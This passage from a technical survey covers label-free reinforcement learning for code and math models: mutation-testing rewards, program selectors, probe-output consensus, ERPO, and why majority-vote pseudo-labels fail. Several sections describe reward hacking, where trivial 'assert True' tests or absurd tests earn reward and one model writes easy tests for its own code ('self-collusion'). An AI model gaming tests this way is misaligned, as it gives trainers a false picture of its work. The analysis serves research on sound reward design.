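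ZeroCoder closes the loophole with *mutation testing*, an established technique for measuring how much a test can detect. A tool makes small changes to the selected program, for example replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and each changed copy is a mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if the mutant fails it. The reward for a test is

$$r = r_{\text{agree}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{mut}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

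Here $r_{\text{agree}}$ is 1 if the selected program passes the test and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{mut}}$ is the share of mutants the test kills, and $r_{\text{format}}$ is −1 if the test can't run and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ rises smoothly from 1.0 to 1.5 over the run, so the tester first learns to write valid tests and then to write demanding ones. At the start, `assert True` receives a reward of 1.0, while a test that the selected program passes and that kills three of four mutants receives 1.75.

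As published, the mutation term doesn't require the original program to pass the test, so a reimplementation should add that condition. Without it, a test with an absurd expected output earns nothing for agreement but still receives the full $\lambda$, because every mutant fails it. By the end of the run, $\lambda$ is 1.5, which is more than a valid test earns if it kills fewer than a third of the mutants. The reported results suggest that the actual code includes such a check. Before training, the reference solution failed the smallest model's tests 82.5% of the time on LiveCodeBench, yet the tests' mutation score, which has a similar formula, was only 3.0%.

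Mutation also can't correct a wrong selection. In the worked example, the trainer would draw C, D or E as its stand-in for a correct program. Then t4 and t5 would get the point for agreement, and the correct tests t2 and t3 would not. If a mutation happened to repair the bug, the repaired program would count as a mutant for t4 to kill. Both roles would therefore move towards the misreading, with the coder writing more programs like C and the tester writing more tests like t4.

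Other systems avoid this by using ground truth. Wang, Yang and colleagues also train one model to write both programs and tests, but they reward its programs for passing trusted tests. They reward a generated test for rejecting programs that fail the trusted tests, but only if it accepts every program that passes them. They note that rewarding acceptance alone would encourage trivial tests.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, describe a further risk when one model writes both the programs and the tests. If it can read the programs while writing tests, it can write easy tests for its own code, because the reward it gains on the programs makes up for the reward it loses on the tests. They call this self-collusion. Hiding the programs, as ZeroCoder does, prevents self-collusion but leads to generic tests that miss bugs specific to one program. Code-A1 instead trains separate models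 to write programs and tests, gives them opposing rewards, and lets the tester read the code. It checks every test against a ground-truth solution, because otherwise the tester could earn reward by writing incorrect tests.

### Choosing problems by the rank of the matrix

Before training, Fan and colleagues remove problems that would provide little signal. ZeroCoder has no correct answers to show which problems the policy solves only some of the time, so it uses the rank of the passing matrix, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row can be built by adding and scaling the others.

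The matrix of test results has rank 0 if no program passes any test, and rank 1 if all the programs that pass anything pass the same tests. A rank of 2 or more requires at least two programs that each pass something but pass different tests. ZeroCoder samples each problem once with the untrained policy and keeps it if the rank is at least 2. Depending on the model, this left between 990 and 1,396 of the 5,000 training problems in APPS, a collection from coding websites. The 7-billion-parameter model did worse when all the problems were kept, and also with a stricter threshold of 4, which left only a few hundred.

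Rank measures disagreement but doesn't indicate which side is right. The worked example has rank 2 and would stay in the training set, but so would a problem on which the policy makes two different mistakes and never finds the solution.

### Results on three models

Fan and colleagues trained three models for 150 steps with 32 problems per step. They measured each model's accuracy with a single response, generated by choosing the most probable token at each position. Each score below is the average of six results: MBPP (short Python exercises), LiveCodeBench, Codeforces contest problems, and the three difficulty levels of APPS.

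| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Fixed synthetic tests | 17.1 | 29.6 | 31.1 |
| New tests each step, untrained tester | 16.6 | 30.3 | 32.9 |
| ZeroCoder, MaxPass | 18.8 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| ZeroCoder, CodeT | 20.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| ZeroCoder, B4 with $\beta_0 = 10^4$ | 19.5 | 34.6 | 39.8 |
| ZeroCoder, B4 with $\beta_0 = 10^5$ | 19.0 | 33.5 | 36.3 |
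| ZeroCoder, recalibrated B4, 10 labelled problems | 21.1 | 35.8 | 42.2 |
| Correct solutions and tests | 21.6 | 35.4 | 43.2 |

All 12 ZeroCoder runs without labels scored higher than the untrained model, while all six runs that trained only the coder scored lower. For the 7B model, the better B4 setting recovered 60% of the gain from training on ground truth, and CodeT recovered about 20%.

Fan and colleagues conclude from the two losing baselines that the tester must improve along with the coder. This may be true, but the baselines also differ from ZeroCoder in having no selector and rewarding a program only if it passes every generated test, so one wrong test leaves all the correct programs unrewarded. The untrained 7B model's tests were right 84% of the time on LiveCodeBench and 69% on MBPP. If errors were independent, eight tests would all be right only 26% and 5% of the time, respectively.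 A run with a selector and an untrained tester would separate the two explanations, but Fan and colleagues don't report one.

The size of the drop in the baselines also depends heavily on a few problems. The hardest APPS level has only 60 test problems but counts for a sixth of the average. With an untrained tester, the 7B model went from solving 11 of them to 5, which accounts for almost all of the fall in its average from 34.7 to 32.9.

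Differences between selectors are harder to trust. The two B4 settings differ by a factor of ten in one parameter and finished 3.5 points apart on the 7B model, and a trainer without labels could not tell which to use. When Fan and colleagues repeated the runs with correct rewards on 10 labelled problems, the better B4 setting's score fell from 39.8 to 37.1. Ten correct labels are unlikely to do harm, so a gap of two or three points may only be variation between runs.

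When Fan and colleagues removed the mutation term but kept the recalibrated selector, which uses 10 labelled problems, the 7B model's score fell from 42.2 to 35.3, barely above the 34.7 it had before training. The other two models lost about two points each. Qwen3-4B's average for test generation also ended below its starting point, at 45.8 against 49.8. These results are better evidence than the baselines that the tester's quality matters, because only the mutation term changed.

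With the mutation term, the 7B model wrote more demanding tests. For a task that involved grouping consecutive duplicates in a list, for example, the trained tester checked the empty list, which the untrained one had missed. More demanding tests were not always more accurate. On LiveCodeBench, the run with CodeT raised test accuracy from 84.4% to 91.3% and the share of mutants killed from 6.2% to 15.2%. The run with the better B4 setting killed 20.1% of mutants, but its test accuracy fell to 75.2%. It still produced the best programs of any run without labels.

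Fan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 62.7% in test generation with the recalibrated selector. Most of that average comes from the 1.5B model, which started with very few valid tests and improved by 161%. The other two models improved by 3% and 24%. Some of the 1.5B model's gain probably has little to do with learning to write tests, because the accuracy of its generated tests on LiveCodeBench rose from 17.5% to 46.1% even when it trained only as a coder on fixed tests.

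### Selector drift and ten labelled problems

A selector's assumptions may suit the policy early in training but not later. Fan and colleagues measured the share of selected programs that failed the official tests on 300 training problems at successive checkpoints. For MaxPass, CodeT and B4 with fixed settings, this error rate fluctuated and sometimes rose during training. They call the decline in selection accuracy *selector drift*. MaxPass works best when tests are reliable, and CodeT works best when correct programs are common, but training changes both conditions.

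The remedy is to retune B4 as the policy changes. Before each step, the current policy writes programs and tests for 10 problems that have trusted solutions and tests. The trainer tries 80 combinations of $\beta_0$ and $\alpha$, keeps the one whose selected programs most often pass the trusted tests, and uses it to compute rewards on the unlabelled problems. The 10 labelled problems also supply correct rewards.

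To make the comparison fair, Fan and colleagues gave the fixed selectors the same 10 problems for rewards. On the 7B model, the best fixed selector scored 37.4 and the recalibrated selector scored 42.2, one point below training on ground truth. The recalibrated selector also had the lowest selection error throughout the run. On the other two models, it beat the best fixed selector by only 1.4 and 2.0 points.

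Ten labelled problems allow only 11 possible scores, so many of the 80 combinations must tie, but Fan and colleagues found that using 50 or 100 problems gave similar results. For the 7B model, an average step took 574 seconds, of which recalibration took 11 and running the programs and their mutants took 478. At that rate, 150 steps take about 24 hours on the four A100 GPUs they used.

Recalibration changes how B4 weighs the evidence in the matrix, but not the evidence itself. In the worked example, C, D and E beat A and B by a factor of at least 14 under all 80 combinations. Only different tests or programs, or information from outside the model, would change the outcome.

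More exact arithmetic wouldn't help either. B4 treats each group as entirely correct or entirely wrong. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) compared this shortcut with an exact calculation of each program's chance of being correct. At B4's usual settings, the two methods picked the same programs in all 2,421 comparisons on one collection of matrices and in all 4,035 on another. Across the 80 combinations of settings that ZeroCoder searches, the choice changed in only 85 of 107,600 comparisons on the second collection. B4's wrong choices therefore almost always come from the settings or the matrix itself.

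In that second collection, a selector often has no correct program to choose. The collection contains 1,345 matrices from a 7-billion-parameter model on contest-style problems, each with 16 programs. In 774 of them, no program passed the available held-out tests. B4 assumes that at least one program is correct, so using it as a reward would have reinforced a wrong program in each of those 774 cases.

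In one of these matrices, 12 programs pass only the first of 15 generated tests, one program passes 14 and another passes all 15. CodeT's plain product scores these groups 12, 14 and 15, so the program that passes all 15 tests ranks first. All 16 programs are wrong, but this one would receive the only reward and an advantage of +3.87.

Correct programs can also get different results on the generated tests, for example when a problem allows several valid outputs and a test accepts only one. CodeT and B4 then put these programs in separate groups and may reward only one group, or neither. In 156 of the 1,345 matrices, at least two programs passed the held-out tests but got different results on the generated ones. Some of these programs may have bugs that the held-out tests missed, since the archive kept at most eight such tests per problem.

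ZeroCoder's runs were too short to show how such errors build up. Because the updates alternate, the coder gets only about 75 updates in 150 steps. At 32 problems per step, the run covers 4,800 problem draws, or three to five passes through the filtered training set. Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote runs on the DAPO problems were still improving at step 150 and declined only later. ZeroCoder's results therefore show that rewarding agreement with generated tests can improve a model over a short run, but not whether longer training would collapse.

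## Rewarding programs whose outputs agree with each other

In the task of adding the first and last numbers in a list, two tests with wrong expected outputs helped the buggy programs win. A trainer can avoid wrong expected outputs by having the model write only *probe inputs*, which are test inputs with no expected outputs. The trainer then runs every program on them and takes a vote over the outputs.

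Test inputs are easier for a model to write than expected outputs, because an input only has to follow the input format, while predicting an output requires solving the problem. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) treated the most common output for each input as correct and trained a model to prefer programs that matched more of these outputs. DeepSeek-Coder-7B's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 21.1% to 24.6%, but they also took votes over programs from a stronger model.

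### The Probe Consensus Reward

The Probe Consensus Reward comes from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the model writes 10 probe inputs for each problem, one at a time. Each prompt lists the earlier inputs and asks for one with a different structure. The trainer adds the example inputs from the problem statement and keeps the same probes for the whole run.
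2. At each training step, the policy writes 16 programs per problem, and the trainer runs them all on every probe.
3. For each probe, the trainer finds the most common output. If several outputs tie, they all count as the majority.
4. Each program's score is the share of probes on which its output is in the majority.

With $K$ probes, $z_{ij}$ for the output of program $i$ on probe $j$, and $\mathcal{M}_j$ for the set of majority outputs on that probe, the score is

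$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{z_{ij} \in \mathcal{M}_j\}$$

A program that crashes or runs out of time on a probe gets no credit or vote for that probe, so failure can't become the majority result, as it could in TTRL's pseudo-code. But if 15 of the 16 programs crash, the remaining program's output becomes the majority. Invalid probes are another weak point, because correct programs may differ in how they handle an input that breaks the problem's constraints. The model is prompted to check the constraints, but the procedure has no separate check.

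The reward also ignores the outputs printed next to the example inputs, which Cho and colleagues use to discard programs first.

Majority voting on code can be done without running it. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the programs' syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, after replacing the names of variables and functions with placeholders. A program from the largest group of identical trees becomes the target, and half of the reward measures how closely the text of each rollout resembles it. This avoids execution, but it measures whether programs look alike instead of whether they behave alike. A loop and a one-line expression that compute the same result have different trees, while a program that differs from the target only in having `range(n)` instead of `range(n+1)` gets a nearly perfect similarity score.

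### How often high-scoring programs are wrong

Xu and colleagues compared the scores with hidden tests on LiveCodeBench. The table gives the share of programs that failed.

| Consensus score | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| 0.5 or less | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| 0.9 or more | 50.7% | 54.6% |
| 1.0 | 44.2% | 51.9% |

They conclude that low agreement is strong evidence against a program, whereas high agreement doesn't guarantee that it is correct. The point about high agreement is clearly right, since a program that is in the majority on every probe is wrong about half the time. The point about low agreement should take into account that about 74% of all the programs these models write for LiveCodeBench are wrong. If the scored programs came from the untrained models, a perfect score multiplies the odds that a Qwen3-4B program is correct by about 3.6, and a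 score of 0.5 or less divides them by about 4. The evidence is then almost equally strong in both directions, and most of the asymmetry in the table comes from how rarely the models are right.

Some of this evidence is also no use to GRPO, which compares programs only within one problem. The table appears to pool programs from all problems. Programs agree more on easy problems, so the score can look informative simply because it separates easy problems from hard ones. Zhang, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus*, grouped programs with identical outputs and measured the entropy of the groups, which is lower when more programs agree. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this entropy had a correlation of −0.72 with the share of correct programs.

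More probes help, but going from 10 to 20 adds little. The chance that a correct program from Qwen3-4B outscores a wrong one is 0.71 with one generated probe, 0.79 with 10 and 0.80 with 20.

Two of Xu and colleagues' cases show that the score depends on how wrong answers are distributed and whether the probes expose them. In the first, the task is to count the arrays that satisfy certain bounds. On one probe, seven of the 16 programs output 2, four output 3, three output 0 and two output 1. The seven are correct and win with less than half the votes because the wrong programs are split among three answers. In the second, a program must add up the powers of a number $N$ from $N^0$ to $N^M$ and print "inf" if the total exceeds a billion. All 16 programs agree on all the probes, which include $N=2$ with $M=20$ and $M=30$. No probe tests $N=2$ with $M=29$, where the total first passes a billion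 and two of the programs fail. All 16 score 1.0, so the group has no effect on training.

In the first case, wrong programs give different outputs, as the method assumes. *UCoder* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives a guarantee from this assumption. Suppose that any two wrong programs give the same output on a single test with probability at most $p$. Then the chance that any two of $n$ programs are both wrong and match on all $T$ tests is at most $n^2p^T$. With 16 programs and $p=0.5$, this bound is 25% for 10 tests and 0.02% for 20, so with 20 tests wrong programs would almost never form a group. The calculation assumes that matching on one test doesn't make two wrong programs more likely to match on another. But programs that share a bug match on every test, so $p$ is 1 and the guarantee no longer holds.

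### Five programs with the same bug

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for the first-and-last task. Three are correct. The other five share a bug that appears only when the list has a single number. They return that number instead of adding it to itself. The model writes three probes.

| Programs | Probe 2, 3 | Probe 1, 2, 3 | Probe 4 | Score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 5 | 4 | 8 | 0.67 | −1.29 |
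| Five buggy | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | +0.77 |

The third probe exposes the bug, but the wrong output wins the vote five to three, so the update makes the buggy programs more likely and the correct ones less likely.

The correct programs got credit for two of the three probes, but under GRPO this doesn't reduce their penalty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so when a group has only two different scores, the size of the gap between them cancels out. The advantages would be the same if the correct programs had lost all three votes. RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives −0.24 to the correct programs and +0.14 to the buggy ones, a third of what it would give if the correct and buggy programs had disagreed on every probe.

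A single program can also change the outcome. With four buggy programs and four correct ones, the outputs 4 and 8 tie on the third probe, so all eight programs score 1.0 and the policy doesn't change.

If the model had predicted the correct outputs for all three probes, including 8 for the third, the correct programs would have passed three tests and the buggy ones two. MaxPass would then have picked the correct programs even though there were fewer of them. When the outputs come from the programs being judged, there is no such independent evidence.

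*DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two sources of expected test outputs for selecting among programs. It filtered 20 programs per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the easy problems of LiveCodeBench. Without filtering, 33.9% of the submitted programs were correct. Filtering raised this to 48.6% when the expected outputs came from running generated programs, and to 54.2% when the model predicted them directly. Han and colleagues suggest that outputs taken from the candidates add little when most candidates are right, and mislead when most are wrong. Predicted outputs can also repeat a misreading of the problem, but they give the model a second chance to read it correctly.

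### Training directly on the score

Xu and colleagues used the consensus score as the reward in ordinary GRPO and trained on the LiveCodeBench problems for 150 steps. Qwen3-4B's pass@1 rose from 26.0% to 27.8%, but its pass@16 fell from 34.4% to 30.9%. The trained model was slightly more reliable on some problems but failed all 16 attempts on others that it could solve before training. With 256 attempts, the drop was larger, from 40.1% to 31.9%. The gain in pass@1 also didn't carry over to three other benchmarks, where the average fell from 13.8% to 13.3%.

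Launer and colleagues ran a similar test earlier in 2026 with a stricter reward. Their trainer finds the program whose outputs agree most with the others' and gives a reward of 1 to programs that match it on every input and 0 to the rest. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy for a single response rose from 30.8% to 36.9%, a larger gain than Xu and colleagues got. But the share of problems with at least one correct program among 64 fell from 48.9% to 45.0%. On problems held out of training, single-response accuracy rose from 31.6% to 34.3%, a gain smaller than the standard error of either figure.

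Launer and colleagues used the benchmark's own test inputs, so poor probes can't explain the loss. They attribute it to programs that agree on wrong solutions. Before training, a vote over 64 programs was already correct on 41.2% of the problems, more than the trained model achieved with one response. Voting with the trained model was no better (40.5%). Training mostly gave single responses the accuracy that voting already provided. This is useful if the model has to answer with one sample, but it doesn't extend what the model can solve.

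### Penalizing the low-scoring half

Xu and colleagues' remedy is entropy-regularized rank-masked policy optimization (ERPO). It ranks the programs by their usual GRPO advantages and sets the advantages of the top half to zero. Only the lower half affects the update, and most of its advantages are negative, so training mainly pushes the policy away from programs with unusual outputs. The aim is to use disagreement as evidence of error without rewarding programs for agreeing.

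GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, but after masking the sum is usually negative. The update then takes probability from the sampled programs without giving it to any particular alternative, which tends to spread the distribution out. To keep this in check, ERPO adds a penalty when the average token entropy $H$ exceeds a ceiling:

$$\mathcal{L}_H = 0.5 \cdot \max(0,\; H - 0.5)^2$$

Below the ceiling the penalty is zero, so it doesn't prevent the policy from losing variety.

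Xu and colleagues compare ERPO with a simpler negative-only method that penalizes programs scoring under 0.5 and ignores the rest. They also train on the public tests that come with each problem, which have trusted outputs but don't cover every case.

| Training on LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-4B pass@1 | Qwen3-4B pass@16 | Qwen3-8B pass@1 | Qwen3-8B pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 34.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |
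| GRPO on consensus score | 27.8 | 30.9 | 26.3 | 29.1 |
| Negative-only | 25.7 | 39.4 | 25.9 | 39.4 |
| ERPO | 36.7 | 46.3 | 35.1 | 50.9 |
| GRPO on public tests | 33.8 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 37.1 |

ERPO beats every alternative, including the one with trusted tests, and the result holds across three runs with Qwen3-4B (mean 36.6%, standard deviation 0.3). When Xu and colleagues trained on the CodeContests problems instead, public tests did slightly better in pass@1 (42.2% against 41.5%), but ERPO was still well ahead in pass@16. The negative-only method improves pass@16 but not pass@1. In the Qwen3-8B run, its entropy grew out of control after about 50 steps and accuracy collapsed. For methods that collapse like this, Xu and colleagues report the last checkpoint before the collapse, so the table shows higher accuracy than these methods had at the end of training.

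It is less clear why ERPO works. Its mask doesn't protect a correct minority. In the eight-program example, the mask removes four of the five buggy programs, which tied for the top score. The fifth keeps its advantage of +0.77, and the three correct programs each keep theirs of −1.29. So ERPO penalizes the correct programs exactly as much as plain GRPO does and still reinforces a buggy one. An implementation could set the leftover positive advantage to zero, but the correct programs would still be penalized. The negative-only method would skip this group because no program scores under 0.5.

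Success also doesn't seem to depend on removing all positive updates. On Qwen3-4B, masking a quarter of each group worked about as well as masking half, reaching 36.9% pass@1 and 46.3% pass@16. If 10 programs in a group of 16 agree on everything, masking a quarter still leaves six with positive advantages. Masking a tenth reached only 29.8% and 36.6%. Xu and colleagues tried several entropy ceilings but report no run with the mask and without a ceiling, so it is unknown how much each contributes separately.

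Results on other benchmarks suggest that the models learned something general about writing programs. After training on LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-4B rose from 25.1% to 42.1% on CodeContests, about the same as the 41.6% it reached when trained on CodeContests itself. Both models ran in non-thinking mode, so part of the gain may come from recovering ability that this mode suppressed. Another part may come from fewer crashes and timeouts, which always lower the score. Comparing response lengths and failure rates before and after training would test both explanations.

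### Giving agreement less weight

Zhang and colleagues also train on output agreement, but they give weak majorities less influence. For each problem, they sample 15 programs and train the model to prefer the one that agrees most with the rest over up to three that agree less. They multiply the loss for each preference pair by the preferred program's consensus score. They also drop problems on which the programs all behave alike or differ too much.

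Average accuracy over several benchmarks rose by one to three points on three models of about 7 billion parameters, for example from 71.6% to 74.4% on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Without the weights or the problem filter, the same kind of training barely changed accuracy on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and lowered it on the other two models. Zhang and colleagues also reran Jiao and colleagues' method using only each model's own programs and got similar results. However, Zhang and colleagues chose the filter's threshold on a labelled validation set, so their method still relies partly on ground truth.

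Agreement can also be a small term in a reward that mostly measures something else. In *Option-GRPO*, Kadam (2026) trains Qwen3-32B to use unfamiliar software libraries. The main part of the reward rises from 0 to 1 as a program parses, runs, returns the right type and passes tests derived from the library's type annotations. In the last phase of training, Kadam adds 0.1 times the share of programs in the group that produce the same output. Passing the tests adds 0.3 to the reward for returning the right type, so agreement alone can't make up for failing them.

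However, even a weight of 0.1 gives agreement its full effect when all the programs in a group earn the same reward on the other terms. Suppose 10 of 16 such programs produce one output and six produce another. Their total rewards differ by only 0.025, but GRPO rescales this to advantages of +0.77 and −1.29, the same as in the eight-program example. Kadam's complete system solved 61.4% of the tasks, against 52.7% for GRPO with the execution reward alone. The agreement term's contribution to this gain is unknown, because Kadam didn't test it separately and the two runs also differed in the curriculum, the action space and a reward for code quality.

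## Checking whether the majority is right: shared errors among samples

Every consensus reward uses agreement as evidence of correctness, whether the trainer counts final answers, passed tests or program outputs. When 40 of 64 samples give the same answer, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of 40 independent solvers, because all 64 samples come from one policy. A misconception that leads one sample to a wrong answer will often lead others to the same one.

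### What a larger vote finds

The samples are independent given the prompt, because the policy generates each one without access to the others. But they all come from the same distribution over answers, so drawing more samples only identifies the policy's most probable answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is correct.

Take a question with two possible answers, where the policy gives the right one 40% of the time. For an odd number of samples $n$, the chance that the majority is right is

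$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.4^{k}\, 0.6^{\,n-k}$$

The majority is right 32% of the time with 5 samples, 20% with 17 and 5% with 65. A single sample is right 40% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy here, and adding samples lowers it further. If the policy gave the right answer 60% of the time, the majority would be right 68%, 80% and 95% of the time.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the favorable half of this result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its premises: the voters choose between two options, decide independently, and all have the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Under these premises, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

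For samples on a single prompt, independence holds. The premise that can fail is competence, because on some prompts the policy is more likely to be wrong than right. (With more than two possible answers, the correct one doesn't need half the probability, but it must be more likely than any single wrong answer.)

A high average accuracy doesn't fix this. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) states that the theorem still holds for independent voters of unequal ability if their mean competence exceeds one half. But that mean is taken over voters who answer the same question, whereas pass@1 is a mean over questions. For example, a policy that is right 90% of the time on half of its two-answer problems and 30% of the time on the other half has a pass@1 of 60%. Applying the theorem to that figure would give 95% accuracy with 65 votes. The vote is actually right on nearly all of the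 first half and almost none of the second, so its accuracy is about 50%, which is worse than a single response.

Across all the problems, the same failure appears as a lack of independence between samples. If one sample is wrong, the problem is probably from the harder half, so the next sample is likely to be wrong too. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* points out that the jury theorem as stated does not hold without independence. Across problems, the correlation between the errors of two samples is the variance of the policy's accuracy from problem to problem, divided by $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average accuracy. In the example, it is 0.09/0.24, or about 0.38. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured an average correlation of 0.68 over five benchmarks for repeated samples from one model. A correlation that high means the model got most problems right either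 nearly always or nearly never.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to panels of language models:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here $k$ is the number of votes and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With Liu's value of $\rho = 0.68$, 64 samples are equivalent to 1.46 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 1.47. The formula accounts only for whether each vote is right, so it understates how much voting helps when the wrong answers are scattered and cannot outvote the correct one. Still, when Liu took votes over samples from Qwen3-235B, accuracy stopped rising at about 8 samples.

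### Two sources of wrong pseudo-labels

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two ways in which a vote can produce a wrong pseudo-label. Let $B$ be 1 if the policy's most likely answer to a problem is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the chance that a vote over $m$ samples picks something other than the most likely answer. With two possible answers, the chance of a wrong pseudo-label is

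$$U = B + (1-2B)\,V$$

They also prove that $V \le e^{-2m(p-1/2)^2}$, where $p$ is the policy's chance of giving the correct answer. So sampling variation shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows, while $B$ doesn't depend on $m$. The bound is loose at practical sample sizes. In the 40% example with 65 samples, it guarantees only that $V$ is at most about 0.27, while the true value is 0.05.

When the most likely answer is wrong ($B=1$), $U = 1-V$, so a pseudo-label can be correct only through sampling variation. Adding samples to the vote therefore makes the labels worse on these problems, though it improves them on problems where the most likely answer is right ($B=0$). As the number of samples grows, label accuracy for a fixed policy approaches the share of problems with $B=0$.

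Wang and colleagues compared votes over 16, 32 and 64 samples while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on 83 AMC problems. Votes over more samples gave steadier pseudo-labels and a steadier rise in accuracy, as one would expect, since they are less affected by sampling variation. A trainer can estimate this variation without knowing the correct answers by drawing a second batch of samples from the same policy and counting how often the winning answer changes.

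No such check exists for $B$. Suppose there are two answer keys for the same problem, one listing the policy's most likely answer and the other its second most likely. The samples are the same whichever key is right, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two cases. The most likely answer is also often wrong where the method would be most useful. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wu, Tan and colleagues) reports that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks.

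A larger majority is some evidence that its answer is right, but the strength of that evidence varies a lot. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, at 50 samples per question. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate overall, and its samples agreed less. When at least 80% of them did agree, the majority was wrong 36% of the time. Across models and prompts, the rank correlation between the size of the majority and its correctness was 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME.

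Many of these errors were systematic rather than sampling noise. The 53 people wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who ran it. A few questions may have a wrong answer key, which would inflate these figures. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority still chose the same content on only 35%. A trainer using multiple-choice problems could therefore shuffle the options separately for each sample, so that votes caused by a preference for one letter fall on different answers.

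Agreement is even weaker evidence of correctness once training has raised it. In a training run by Wang and colleagues with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, agreement approached 100% while nearly all the pseudo-labels stayed wrong.

### Lucky hits

Zuo and colleagues argue that most rewards stay correct even when the pseudo-label is wrong, because the model's wrong answers are scattered and few of them match it. They call these correct rewards "lucky hits". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began TTRL training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rollouts got the right reward. The most common answer made up 16.6% of the model's predictions.

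The size of the effect follows from two shares. Suppose the pseudo-label is wrong, a share $s$ of the rollouts give it as their answer, and a share $c$ give the correct answer. The first group gets 1 and should get 0. The second gets 0 and should get 1. All the other rollouts correctly get 0, so

$$\text{reward accuracy} = 1 - s - c$$

Reward accuracy is 100% when the pseudo-label is right. Zuo and colleagues' averages therefore give $0.92 = 0.37 + 0.63\,(1-s-c)$, so $s+c$ is about 13% on the problems with wrong labels.

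If a question has only two possible answers, $s+c=1$ and reward accuracy is zero, because every rollout gets the wrong reward. Lucky hits require many possible answers, such as the thousand on AIME, and a policy that spreads its mistakes over them.

Even when lucky hits are common, reward accuracy is a poor predictor of how an update will change the model. Before training, the model's pass@1 on AIME was 12.9%. A reward of 0 for every rollout would therefore have been about 87% accurate, but the model would have learned nothing from it.

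Which rollouts get a positive advantage matters more than reward accuracy, and when the pseudo-label is wrong, all of those rollouts are wrong, as in the earlier divisor groups. Suppose a group of 32 has four answers of 12, three of the correct 24, and 25 scattered over other values. Reward accuracy is $1 - 4/32 - 3/32$, or 78%, but GRPO gives +2.65 to each of the four rollouts that end in 12 and −0.38 to each of the others. It therefore reinforces 12 and penalizes each correct rollout as much as each of the scattered wrong ones.

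Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a more useful measure for noisy rewards:

$$J = \Pr(\text{reward } 1 \mid \text{correct}) - \Pr(\text{reward } 1 \mid \text{wrong})$$

In their model of GRPO on one prompt, the probability of a correct response grows if $J$ is positive and shrinks if $J$ is negative. The amount of noise changes the speed but not the direction. They tested this by corrupting the rewards of Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks, and validation accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

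When the pseudo-label is wrong, no correct rollout gets a reward. If the group contains any correct rollouts, $J = -s/(1-c)$, which is always negative. In the example it is −0.14, even though the reward accuracy is 78%. Averaging $J$ over problems can hide these negative values, because $J$ is 1 on every problem with a right label.

Scattered answers do limit the harm from rewarding a wrong answer, though less than you would expect from the reward accuracy. Under GRPO, the sum of the positive advantages in a group, divided by the number of rollouts, is $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, where $s$ is the winning answer's share of the votes. This is 0.37 when the share is a sixth and 0.50 when it is half, so a wrong answer that wins with a sixth of the votes still gets about three quarters as much total reinforcement as one that wins with half.

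TTRL may have worked on AIME mostly by training the model to answer reliably what it could already answer by vote. The pseudo-labels were right for 37% of the problems, or about 11 of 30, and on those the update reinforced correct answers. After training, pass@1 was 40.2%, equivalent to about 12 problems. These figures fit this explanation, although they don't prove that the problems were the same ones. Improvement may also have spread between problems through the shared parameters, as Wilson and colleagues' gradient measurements suggest. Under either explanation, the model need not have learned anything useful from the wrong pseudo-labels.

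Lucky hits also become rarer as the policy grows more consistent. Zuo and colleagues report that in this run label accuracy rarely exceeded 50% and reward accuracy stayed above 75%. If both were near those limits at the same time, $s+c$ had risen from 13% to about 50% on the problems with wrong labels.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Samples from one policy share its systematic errors, so an obvious remedy is to collect votes from several models. This helps less the more often the models make the same mistakes.

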